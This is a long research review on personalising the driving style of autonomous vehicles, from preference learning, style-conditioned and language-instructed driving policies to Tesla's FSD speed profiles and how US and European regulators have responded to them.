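An earlier experiment did use real people, and asked them only for yes-or-no answers. In *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) put four people in a simulated car travelling at 90 km/h and approaching a slower one. The car announced whether it would change lane or stay, and the person pressed a key to answer. Over about 180 16-second episodes, the researchers varied the gap to the car ahead, the gap to a car behind in the next lane, and that car's speed.

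A small neural network learned from the answers. A yes made the announced action more likely in similar traffic, and a no made it less likely. In a second session, the participants chose for themselves when to change lane, and the researchers checked whether the network predicted their choices.

To be consistent, someone who approves of changing lane in a particular situation should disapprove of staying in lane in that situation. Three people met this condition in 79% to 89% of trials, but the fourth did so in only 44%, and the researchers dropped that person's data. For the other three, networks trained on their own answers predicted their choices with an average accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 75.7% for networks trained on someone else's. But for at least one of them, another person's network did just as well as their own. A study of three people can show that the method works in principle,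 but it is too small to measure reliably how much personal training adds.

Answering yes or no takes little effort, but each answer applies to only one decision. If a passenger rejects a lane change, the answer doesn't show whether the gap was too small or the change came too early. The network needs many answers in different traffic to learn the reason, so each participant spent about 48 minutes in the training episodes.

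### Learning from takeovers

In everyday driving, takeovers could replace most of these questions if the car can identify those that reflect a preference. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed only 6,206 after removing turns, deliberate lane changes, stops at lights or signs, and unclear cases.

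The timing of the remaining takeovers can be misleading. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers made while closing in on the car ahead, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before, meaning the danger peaked after the takeover. The driving just after a takeover may therefore be a recovery from a situation the driver would have liked to avoid. A car that copied this driving would repeat the late reaction as well as the correction.

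Schwager and colleagues' Porsche system leaves the steering to the driver. It plans ahead using a map, slows down for bends and never exceeds the speed limit. Earlier work had found that drivers intervene consistently at particular places, such as a few bends on their commute, but not in similar bends elsewhere. The adaptive version therefore learns a speed profile specific to the route instead of a general driving style.

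After each drive, the algorithm processes every pedal correction in four steps.

1. It stretches the correction backwards, because drivers react late. A point at distance d moves to d − 0.5 × (d_end − d), where d_end is the point at which the correction ended. If someone pressed the accelerator from 400 to 500 metres along the road, the new correction runs from 350 to 500 metres. The start can move back by at most three seconds of driving, and by less near sharp bends.
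2. It adjusts the speeds so that the earlier start joins the rest of the drive without a jump.
3. It averages the result with the system's own speed, because drivers tend to overreact. If the system drove at 70 km/h and the driver at 80, the new speed is 75.
4. It smooths the profile.

The next drive starts from the new profile. If the driver speeds up to 80 km/h again, the speed after that will be 77.5 km/h. Changes to the set speed, which drivers make with a lever, enter the profile without averaging.

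One recorded drive shows why the algorithm does not simply copy the driver. As the car approached two successive drops in the speed limit, the driver pressed the accelerator four times, and each time the system slowed the car down again. The driver explained afterwards that they had wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly. Copying the four bursts of acceleration would have made the slowdown jerky.

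### The Porsche experiment

Schwager and colleagues tested the system in a moving simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. The route, a 4.5 km rural road, took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, participants drove twice with the standard system, correcting it whenever they liked. They then drove with it once without corrections and rated it. They repeated these three drives and the rating with the adaptive system, which had already learned from their second drive with the standard one.

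| Measure | Standard system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time with any takeover active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Time with a pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a set-speed change active | 39.8% | 12.4% |

Both improvements in satisfaction were statistically significant, as was the drop in takeovers. For general satisfaction, 34 people rated the adaptive system higher, three rated the two systems equally and six rated it lower. For the speed profile, 40 preferred the adaptive system. These results are much stronger evidence than a good match with recorded driving, because the people who gave the feedback also judged the result.

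The fall from 54.7% to 23.0% is partly due to how the researchers counted interventions. A driver who set the standard system 5 km/h faster counted as intervening for as long as that setting lasted. The adaptive system saved the setting, so it no longer counted as an intervention on the next drive. Drivers benefited from not having to enter it again, but the time they spent pressing pedals fell less, by a little under half.

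Everyone tried the standard system first because the adaptive one had to learn from their corrections. By the time they reached the adaptive system, they knew the road and the simulator better, which could have raised their ratings and reduced their corrections. The researchers had also told them the systems would adjust to their preferences in some way. A control group that drove the standard system six times would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Nobody made more than two correctable drives with the adaptive version, so it is also unclear whether corrections would eventually stop.

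The most common complaint was that the car did not explain its speed. It might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Participants would have liked an icon or a short text to tell them why. Several said the lack of explanation was their main reason for rating the standard system higher overall, even though they preferred the adaptive system's speeds.

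### From places to situations

A speed profile for one road doesn't help on another. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) instead tried to use the traffic situation to predict what a driver wants. They studied overtaking on a French motorway in a Renault with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a safe distance from the car ahead. One driver made three round trips. On the first, the cruise control was on and the driver wasn't allowed to correct it. On the second, the driver drove manually. On the third, the cruise control was on and the driver could use the accelerator freely.

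The driver mostly intervened when stuck close behind a slower car, well below the desired speed. The researchers sorted 140 overtakes into strong, moderate and nearly flat acceleration profiles. One model learned to choose a profile from measurements such as speed and distance just before the overtake, and a second model adjusted the chosen profile's shape. The first model chose the right profile for 89% of held-out overtakes. Starting from a standard profile keeps the prediction from averaging gentle and urgent overtakes.

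Xu and colleagues left out overtakes in which the driver could have intervened but did not, reasoning that only active driving reveals the acceleration someone wants. But a driver's choice not to intervene suggests that the cruise control was good enough. The method also partly assumes that the driver wants the car to accelerate as they do, because 88 of the 140 examples came from manual driving. The researchers have not yet tested whether the driver prefers the new behaviour, but they have begun a simulator study in which the predictions will control the car.

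### Noise, accidents and missing features

All these methods have to handle inconsistent answers. The Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over many comparisons, but some mistakes are systematic. One participant in Katz's study chose many trajectories in which the car drove backwards, and the reward learned from those choices made the car begin by reversing. The calculation was correct given the answers, but it could not distinguish a misunderstanding or a joke from a real preference for reversing.

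Accidental corrections are harder to undo because each one changes the next drive. The Porsche system learned from every correction, and people found accidental ones difficult and irritating to remove. The averaging step may be part of the reason. If an accidental press raises the speed from 70 to 75 km/h, and the driver brings it back down to 70 on the next drive, the system settles on 72.5. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying the reason for each correction and learning only from corrections that a driver makes repeatedly at the same place. This would filter out most accidental corrections, but drivers would have to correct the car several times before it adapted.

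A more basic problem arises when the reason for a choice is not among the features. In the worked example, the passenger may have chosen B both times because it stayed further from a lorry. The computer would still assign an 80% probability to "gentle", because it compares only "gentle" and "brisk", and both could be wrong. Preferential Bayesian optimisation has a similar limit. It makes fewer assumptions about what the passenger likes, but it can only offer driving that the planner's five weights can produce.

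Katz and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 questions. With the four hand-written features, the best trajectories for almost all of the drivers were nearly identical, as in the study by Sadigh and colleagues. They then added a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned separately from each person's answers. This improved predictions on 75 new comparisons by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers, and the resulting trajectories differed more from person to person. For the remaining driver, predictions with the original features were already more accurate than for anyone else.

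A learned feature needs more answers, however. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues describe the same dilemma for methods that learn from demonstrations, where rewards with a fixed structure are restrictive and more flexible ones need enormous amounts of data. Katz's 100 questions per person covered a single scene with one other car, and a passenger would soon tire of answering that many for each kind of road and traffic.

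Adding more hand-written features does not always help either. Mo and colleagues gave three simulated passengers 256 learning drives of up to a minute at each of three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The computer learned weights for speed, acceleration and predicted sickness. The passengers' average mood score improved in seven of the nine cases, but versions with only two of the features usually did better than the full version, which was best in only one case. Since hard acceleration also makes people sick, more weight on either acceleration or predicted sickness could explain the same choices, and the comparisons could not show which was right.

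One of the simulated passengers, "Zoey", enjoyed speed until her sickness reached 1 on a ten-point scale, when her mood collapsed. When she was simulated as highly susceptible to motion sickness, the learned weights made the car slightly faster, and in one of four test drives her sickness stayed above the threshold for nearly eight seconds. Her average score fell from 0.75 to −33.25. The method could only adjust the weights in a sum, which always lets enough extra speed make up for a little more sickness. Zoey needed a fixed limit on sickness because no amount of extra speed would make up for exceeding it.

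## How is an end-to-end policy made to drive in a chosen style, or like a particular person?

A conventional planner has a few weights that can be adjusted to match a passenger's answers, but an end-to-end policy has millions of parameters, none of which represents comfort or speed. Researchers therefore either train the network to respond to an extra input that describes the desired style, or retrain part of it on driving of that style. Designs range from offering everyone the same settings to fitting part of the system to each driver.

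### Style weights as an input

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) presents a single policy that takes as input the camera image and four style weights, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A user can change the weights while the car is driving, without retraining the policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning combines all objectives into one reward before training, which fixes the trade-off between them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate. After each action, the simulator returns one reward for basic driving, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and one for each of the four styles. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the long-run total of each of the five rewards. The style weights multiply the four style totals, while the weight on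 basic driving stays fixed.

Suppose the car is waiting to join a busy road. Pulling out now is expected to earn 3 points for speed and 1 for comfort, waiting is expected to earn 1 for speed and 4 for comfort, and the two are equally safe. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for comfort, pulling out scores 2.6 and waiting scores 1.6, so the car pulls out. With the weights swapped, pulling out scores 1.4 and waiting scores 3.4, so the car waits.

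The policy must learn to drive sensibly for every mixture of weights. Surmann and colleagues draw new weights at random at the start of each training drive. The algorithm also reuses old experience by rescoring it under different weights, so the policy also learns something about speed from a drive made for comfort.

The weights had the intended effects in the CARLA simulator. On a right turn at a T-junction, the car peaked at about 4.1 m/s (15 km/h) with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all the weight on comfort. Sideways acceleration reached 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with 0.9 m/s² for comfort. In 480 further drives, more weight on comfort reduced jerk and more weight on aggressiveness increased it.

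The car drove poorly. On average, it completed 57% of its route and had a driving score of 42 out of 100, and the task left out traffic lights. Nobody rated the rides. The definition of aggressiveness is also questionable, because the reward function favours hard acceleration and sharp turns. A passenger who is late wants to overtake sooner, but may not want the car to accelerate hard or turn sharply.

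STAGE, the system of Liu and colleagues, reduces style to one number between −1 (conservative) and 1 (aggressive), which the user sets with a slider. It learns to imitate people who deliberately drove in many different ways in a simulator. During training, an encoder converts what the driver did in each situation into a style value and a set of hidden numbers for everything unrelated to style. On a roundabout, for example, speed reflects style, but most of the steering keeps the car on the curve. When the policy drives, the hidden numbers stay at zero and the slider supplies the style value.

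Liu and colleagues fit the style value with the Bradley-Terry formula, using pairs of actions in which one is more aggressive than the other. To save labour, they used a scoring rule instead of people to label the pairs. The rule gives points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for being close to it and for departing from the lane line. The learned preferences therefore reflect the researchers' definition of aggressiveness, and passengers' own preferences matter only when someone moves the slider.

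In simulation, low settings made the car wait behind slower traffic and high settings made it overtake. STAGE safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance on 20 random roads, compared with 62.1% for a version without the hidden numbers. Separating style from the rest of driving seems to improve the car's driving as well as make its style adjustable.

The evidence that the slider matches human style is weaker. Liu and colleagues used STAGE's own scorer to turn a human drive into a sequence of style values, fed the sequence to the policy and measured the result with the same scorer. This shows that the system is consistent with itself. The researchers acknowledge that the same setting can feel different from scene to scene, such as full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction. A passenger might have to keep moving the slider to keep the ride feeling the same.

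### Fine-tuning towards one style

Li and colleagues' TrajHF changes the policy's parameters instead of adding an input. It starts with a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving and shifts it towards a single style. The experiments used aggressive driving, with a training set of 3,835 clips of humans driving that way.

For each scene, the model generates eight trajectories. Half of each trajectory's reward reflects its average distance from the one the aggressive driver took, and half reflects the distance at the end point. The update then compares the eight with one another:

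A_k = (r_k − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r_k is the reward of trajectory k, and A_k is its group-relative advantage. In a simplified example, four trajectories earn rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −6. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the first two trajectories more probable and the last one less probable. The model builds each trajectory in ten denoising steps, and the update adjusts the probability of every step.

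Li and colleagues score each trajectory against the others in its group, so they don't need to train a critic to estimate how good a result each scene allows. But the method can only choose among trajectories the model already produces. If all eight stay behind a cyclist whom the human driver passed, the update favours whichever of those eight comes closest to the recorded pass.

The imitation term, weighted by α, pulls the policy back towards the original model. With α at 0.1, trajectories remained as varied as before fine-tuning. With α at zero, their diversity score fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Li and colleagues chose 0.001, which gave the lowest average distance from the aggressive recordings, although most of the drop in diversity had already occurred at that value.

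Fine-tuning cut the average distance between the model's trajectories and the aggressive recordings by a quarter. It also cut the average distance on ordinary driving by 13%, whereas plain imitation of the same aggressive clips increased it by 18%. However, in both kinds of scene, the closest trajectory in each set of samples was further from the recording than before fine-tuning. The model now produced a narrower range of trajectories.

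Distance cannot show whether the car overtakes, so five professional annotators compared trajectories without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the fine-tuned model at least as aggressive as the original in 75.2% of cases, compared with 65.3% for plain imitation. Ties count as successes in this measure, so an unchanged model could score 100%. The original model had also clearly missed the desired style in all 199 test clips, which left plenty of room for improvement.

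The abstract also reports that TrajHF scored 93.95 on NAVSIM, the benchmark that replays real traffic around the planned trajectory. The score came from the diffusion model before the style step. Li and colleagues trained this version without their company's data, from which all the aggressive clips came, and selected the best of 100 candidate trajectories in each scene. The score is therefore no evidence about the aggressive model's safety, although Li and colleagues cite it in their conclusion as evidence that TrajHF respects the constraints of safe planning while matching an aggressive style.

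In TrajHF, people give feedback by choosing and labelling recordings, and they do not compare the model's own trajectories during training. If a passenger wanted a style between ordinary and aggressive driving, the model would need another dataset and another round of fine-tuning.

### Telling the car what to do

Language lets passengers ask for a style without setting numerical values. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Talk2Drive, an early system of this kind that was tested in a real car. Software transcribed the passenger's speech, and GPT-4 turned the request into code that changed the car's driving parameters. A memory stored earlier requests and reactions.

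*LLM4AD* (2024), a review from the same research group, reports that Talk2Drive cut the takeover rate by at least 56.3% in every driving scenario and eliminated takeovers in some. The rate was between 0.14 and 0.29 without the memory and 0.07 with it. But the scenarios were simple. *Drive My Way* describes them as intersections and parking with few other road users. The language model also only assisted the car's existing driving features and did not drive, according to Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*.

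A follow-up paper, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), cites delays of up to three or four seconds for systems that send requests to a remote model. The paper's system instead runs a smaller model, with about nine billion parameters, in a Lexus. The model takes the camera image, the passenger's words and similar past requests from that passenger's own database, then produces six numbers. Three control how the car corrects its speed, and three control how it steers along its path.

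The most important of the speed numbers, K_p, multiplies the gap between the desired and current speed. If the car is 5 m/s too slow, a K_p of 0.2 gives an acceleration of 1 m/s², and a K_p of 0.4 gives 2 m/s². The request "I'm in a hurry" can therefore make the car accelerate harder by raising K_p. After the trip, the passenger can give feedback, which the system saves with the request, a description of the scene and the six numbers.

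The researchers report up to 76.9% fewer takeovers. They also call this the first end-to-end motion control system of its kind in a real car, but it is not a single network from sensors to path, because a conventional planner still supplies the path. The language model changes how closely and how sharply the car follows that path. It cannot make the car overtake when the planned path stays behind another vehicle.

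*A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) maps natural-language requests to the planning parameters of Apollo, an open-source driving system, for three styles of lane change. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) describes a rerun of Talk2Drive's published code with several language models. The tests exposed safety-relevant failures even in ideal conditions, but were not designed to measure how often such failures would happen on the road.

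In *PADriver* (Kou, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the language model makes the driving decisions, but only in a simple motorway simulator seen from above. A written prompt selects a slow, normal or fast mode. The model describes the scene, rates the danger of each of five possible actions, such as changing lane or speeding up, and picks one. The average speed on completed runs rose from 66 km/h in slow mode to 87 km/h in fast mode, while the number of 30-second runs completed fell from 29 to 17 out of 30. Each decision took 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 87 km/h travels about 34 metres.

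### A user embedding

*Drive My Way* combines spoken-style instructions with a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person's driving habits. It builds on SimLingo, a VLA model trained to imitate an expert driving program in CARLA. The aim is for one model to drive differently for different people, including people whose driving was not in its training data.

Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about themselves, their driving history and their usual reasons for driving. Each drove 20 simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included passing a blocked lane, turning left across traffic, merging, and reacting to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. Because everyone faced the same situations, differences between the recordings reflect the drivers more closely than they would on ordinary roads.

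One network turns the questionnaire into an embedding, and another turns a stretch of driving into an embedding of the same length. Contrastive training pulls the two together if they come from the same person and pushes them apart if they come from different people. The loss for one stretch of driving is:

loss = −log [ exp(s_own / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ) ]

s_own is the similarity between the driving and that driver's own profile, s_j is its similarity to the profile of driver j, and the sum covers all drivers. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between drivers. For example, if there are three drivers, with similarities of 0.8 (own), 0.2 and 0, and τ is 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 0.67. In effect, the networks assign the correct profile a probability of 67%, and training raises it.

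After this training, the car computes a person's embedding from the questionnaire alone, so a new driver doesn't have to record any driving. But two people who give the same answers get the same embedding, however differently they drive, so the method can personalise only as far as the answers predict how someone drives. The method is also sensitive to how the network condenses the text. When the researchers replaced their pooling method with a simple average, the share of test drives that resembled the right group of drivers fell from 0.92 to 0.67 for one person and from 0.83 to 0.25 for another.

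The embedding becomes an extra input to the VLA model. SimLingo's usual output provides a base action, and a new component adds a residual, a small change in speed and steering:

action = base action + residual

This should preserve the model's general competence, since the personal part only has to learn a correction. However, the researchers also fine-tune the part of the base model that predicts the car's path and, to a lesser extent, its language model.

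Fine-tuning uses the same kind of group-relative update as TrajHF, with four samples per situation. The reward is higher the closer the model's action is to the driver's. To stop the model from ignoring the embedding, the researchers also train it on each scene with the embedding of the least similar driver, and scale the recorded action to suit that driver. The paper's formula multiplies the action by the ratio of the original driver's average to the other driver's. This would produce stronger actions for a gentler driver, so the ratio is probably inverted.

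### Adding instructions to the embedding

For short-term wishes, *Drive My Way* accepts instructions. For each scenario, the researchers wrote nine, covering three styles at three levels of directness. The model learns to follow them from a reward with three parts:

R = w_s · safety + w_e · efficiency + w_c · comfort

The safety part checks whether the time to a possible collision stays above a threshold. The efficiency part is highest at a preferred speed, and the comfort part checks that steering and acceleration stay within limits. GPT-5 proposed the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction and scenario, within fixed bounds for each style, and experts reviewed them. This design also contains style weights, but they are used during training, and the passenger never sees them.

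| Result on Bench2Drive | Aggressive | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 79.50 | 82.03 | 82.72 |
| Success rate | 67.36% | 70.95% | 71.56% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 7.72 | 6.34 | 6.18 |
| Travel time (s) | 26.93 | 40.75 | 47.38 |
| Distance to car ahead (m) | 26.37 | 27.60 | 30.05 |

The aggressive instruction saved a lot of time but lowered the driving score by 3.2 points and the success rate by 4.2 percentage points. These scores come from a stricter version of Bench2Drive, in which a route ends at the first collision. Neutral and conservative driving differed little in speed. The variable weights were essential to the effect, since a version with fixed weights averaged 7.86 m/s under the aggressive instruction and 7.75 m/s under the conservative one. The original SimLingo also responded only weakly, averaging 7.66 and 7.21 m/s respectively.

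Five evaluators watched clips and scored them on comfort, efficiency, apparent safety and how well the driving matched the instruction. They gave Drive My Way between 7.2 and 9.3 out of 10, and SimLingo between 6.0 and 7.6. Two of the five rated the conservative clips above the aggressive ones for every model in every type of scenario, and the other three did the reverse. Their scores seem to reflect both how well the car followed the instruction and how they like a car to drive.

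The policy's speed depends on both the driver's profile and the instruction. In emergency-braking scenarios, one cautious driver's version of the policy averaged 4.61 m/s with no instruction and 4.97 m/s when told to be aggressive. For a faster driver, the figures were 8.06 and 9.58 m/s. Even when told to be aggressive, the cautious driver's version was far slower than the faster driver's version with no instruction, which is probably what both drivers would want. However, the extra speed lowered the driving score of the faster driver's version from 95.10 to 84.02.

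### Does the car resemble its driver?

To test the embedding, the researchers trained the policy on 25 of the 30 drivers and held out the other five. They grouped all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving. They then ran the policy with each person's profile and counted how often its driving fell into that person's cluster, which they call the alignment score. Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the policy's driving was to the person's own recordings.

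For comparison, the researchers used the multi-objective method of Surmann and colleagues, calculating each test driver's style weights from measurements of that person's driving.

| Driver | Seen in training | Alignment, embedding | Alignment, style weights | Rating, embedding | Rating, style weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| D2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
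| D3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| D4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The embedding did much better for all four, and only slightly worse with people who were not in the policy's training data. Each alignment score appears to come from 12 routes, three for each of four types of scenario, so 0.92 is 11 out of 12 and 0.83 is 10 out of 12. Across ten drivers in the supplement, scores ranged from 0.67 to 1.00.

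The score measures membership of a group, so two drivers in the same cluster could swap profiles without lowering it. The evaluators' ratings are therefore better evidence of individual likeness, though they measure resemblance rather than preference. All the driving took place in the CARLA simulator, and the researchers list tests on real cars as future work.

### Labels for scenes and models for people

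Researchers have also built shared datasets to compare designs like these. One of them, *StyleDrive* by Hao, Jing and colleagues, labels nearly 30,000 real driving scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. Each scene has one label from rules about speed, acceleration and distance to other cars, adapted to the type of road, and another from a vision-language model given the video.

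Hao and colleagues merged the two labels by counting a scene as aggressive if either source labelled it aggressive, conservative only if both labelled it conservative, and normal otherwise. People checked doubtful cases. Of the scenes, 79.8% were labelled normal, 14.6% aggressive and 5.5% conservative. Because the labels describe scenes, they don't show whether a driver's style changed from one day to the next.

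The benchmark feeds the label to existing end-to-end policies as an extra input. It scores them with a version of NAVSIM's PDM Score in which the standards for comfort, progress and time to collision depend on the style. With the label, the score of DiffusionDrive, a diffusion-based policy, rose from 79.33 to 84.10. Two other policies gained 1.8 and 3.0 points, while a simple network with no view of the road lost 3.7.

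Most of the gain must come from something other than matching the style of the scene, perhaps from differences in how the two versions trained. In one test, Hao and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive the same label in every scene, regardless of how the human had driven. It scored 83.04 with "aggressive", 83.52 with "normal" and 83.90 with "conservative". They take the small drops in score as confirmation that the labels are reliable. But always using "conservative", which is wrong for about 94% of the dataset, kept 4.57 of the 4.77 points gained.

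Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, go further and treat each driver as having their own style. They had 50 people drive four simulated routes of about a kilometre each, repeating two routes eight times and the other two twice. The repetitions make it possible to tell a driver's habits from one-off reactions to traffic.

The researchers describe each drive by the ten measurements that vary most between people. They then compare two sets of drives with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution, and convert it into a similarity score:

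similarity = 1 / (1 + MMD)

The average similarity was 0.941 between drives by the same person and 0.681 between drives by different people, so the measure can distinguish drivers, at least on average.

To personalise a policy, Dong and colleagues first train a small network to calculate the ten measurements from a trajectory and its surroundings. For each driver, they then retrain only the last component of DiffusionDrive, which outputs the trajectory, until the measurements of its planned trajectories match the driver's. The parts that interpret the road stay unchanged.

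Retraining raised the average similarity between policy and driver from 0.6652 to 0.6800. Similarity rose for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other, but the average gain was far smaller than the remaining gap to 0.941. By this measure, the personalised car resembled its driver about as much as a randomly chosen other person did. The personalised policies were also not very specific to their drivers. On the first route, a policy's similarity to its own driver was 0.647, and the similarity between two different drivers' policies was 0.638. On the second route, the figures were 0.714 and 0.672.

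Fine-tuning on broad categories did worse still. Policies retrained on aggressive, normal or conservative driving had average similarities of 0.61 to 0.62 to the drivers they were meant to suit, below the original policy's 0.6652. This supports training on individual drivers' data, although it may also mean that the category training was poor.

In a study with 50 people, 76% preferred the personalised policy to the original on one route and 72% on the other. These majorities are surprisingly large given how little the similarity changed. People may have preferred the personalised policy because it drove better. Its driving score on the researchers' own routes was 70.13, up from 58.22 for the original.

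### What a new passenger has to provide

| Design | From the new passenger | Retraining for that passenger | Computation and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surmann and colleagues | Four weights | None | One shared policy |
| Liu and colleagues (STAGE) | One slider setting | None | One shared policy |
| Li and colleagues (TrajHF) | A choice among styles already trained | None, but one round per style | One fine-tuned model per style |
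| Cui and colleagues (on-board model) | Requests, and feedback after trips | None | A nine-billion-parameter model in the car and a database per person |
| *Drive My Way* | A questionnaire, and instructions if wanted | None | A shared VLA model and one embedding per person |
| Hao and colleagues | One of three labels | None | One shared policy |
| Dong and colleagues | Recordings of their own driving | The trajectory component | One such component per person |

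Retraining for each person makes most sense for a privately owned car, which can collect its owner's driving data over months. A robotaxi passenger may provide no driving data, so a setting, a one-sentence instruction or a stored profile would suit them better.

The alignment scores in *Drive My Way* make the choice between style weights and a user embedding look clearer than it is. The paper compares a VLA model that learned from an expert and uses a user embedding with a much smaller policy that uses style weights. The smaller policy learned to drive by trial and error and completed little more than half of its routes in its original study, so evaluators might have found its driving unlike a person's whatever weights it received. A fair test would use the same network twice, once with weights and once with an embedding.

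An embedding can in principle represent habits that a few weights cannot, such as being bold when merging but careful near cyclists. However, a passenger cannot interpret its numbers, so someone who dislikes the result can only correct it indirectly, by giving an instruction or changing a questionnaire answer. Weights are easy to understand and change, but a passenger has to know what a comfort weight of 0.6 feels like, and the same weights may not suit both a motorway and a car park.

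The two approaches also differ in what they can learn from. Drive My Way learns its embedding by matching profiles to how people drive, which is not always how they want to be driven. Four weights are few enough to estimate from a passenger's comparisons and takeovers, as researchers have done with conventional planners. Surmann et al. and Liu et al. did not try this with their end-to-end policies, so the user has to find the right weights.

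## How far may a car's driving style be adjusted?

A passenger's choice of driving style also affects the cyclists, pedestrians and drivers around the car. The law rules out some styles, and engineers can build further limits into the driving policy. Much of the current debate about these limits concerns Tesla, whose supervised driving system can exceed the speed limit if the driver chooses a setting that allows it.

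### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, defines five speed profiles for the system, known as FSD:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
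| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

The driver selects a profile by rolling a button on the steering wheel, and the car saves the choice to that person's driver profile. FSD bases its speed on this setting as well as the posted limit, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas.

Before October 2025, Tesla drivers could set how far above the limit the car would go. According to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, a button now selects a profile instead of an exact margin, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. An Electrek writer who had been comfortable at 10 km/h over the limit complained that presets are no substitute for choosing the number. Each profile also ties speed to lane changes, so no profile suits a driver who wants to overtake often but stay within the limit.

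XPeng, by contrast, has yet to add driving-style optimisation to its system.

### How US regulators responded

Tesla's earlier profiles, in version 10.3 of the FSD beta, were Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reports that Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, in which the car passes a stop sign without halting. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, forced Tesla to recall the software over this behaviour, even though drivers could choose a different profile.

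Tesla released its Mad Max driving mode in October 2025. Within a day, people had seen cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the limit, according to Electrek. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025).

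NHTSA had already opened an investigation into FSD that month, covering about 2.9 million cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened it, lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most concern cars that ran red lights or entered lanes of oncoming traffic. In December, the agency asked Tesla for the software version, the vehicle's speed at the first alert and some thirty other details for each incident, but not the selected speed profile (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA, 2025). Speeding is not among the violations named in the request either. Tesla's answers may therefore not show whether cars break traffic laws more often when using the faster profiles.

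Robotaxis raise a further problem because their passengers are not driving and can hardly be responsible for the car's speed. In *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, Lambert (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles.

### What Europe allows

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road, whereas European authorities must approve a system before it goes on the road. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Tesla's FSD does more than this regulation covers, so it needs an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law.

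RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted provisional approval in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over at once, and they remain responsible for the driving. The approval covers the Netherlands, and other EU countries can recognise it individually until they vote on approval for the whole bloc.

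Claims Journal (2026) describes two functions that replace the five American profiles in European Teslas: Contextual Max Speed, which adapts to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset, which lets the driver allow speeds above the legal limit. Estonia approved FSD despite concerns about speeding, on the grounds that the driver is ultimately responsible. The Swedish Transport Administration, however, recommends voting against EU approval unless Tesla removes the speeding function, according to Just Auto.

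The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that Speed Offset is illegal, and asked governments to reject both functions. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister came out in favour of fast approval a week later.

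In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In a 30 km/h zone, this lowers the highest permitted speed from 45 to 33 km/h.

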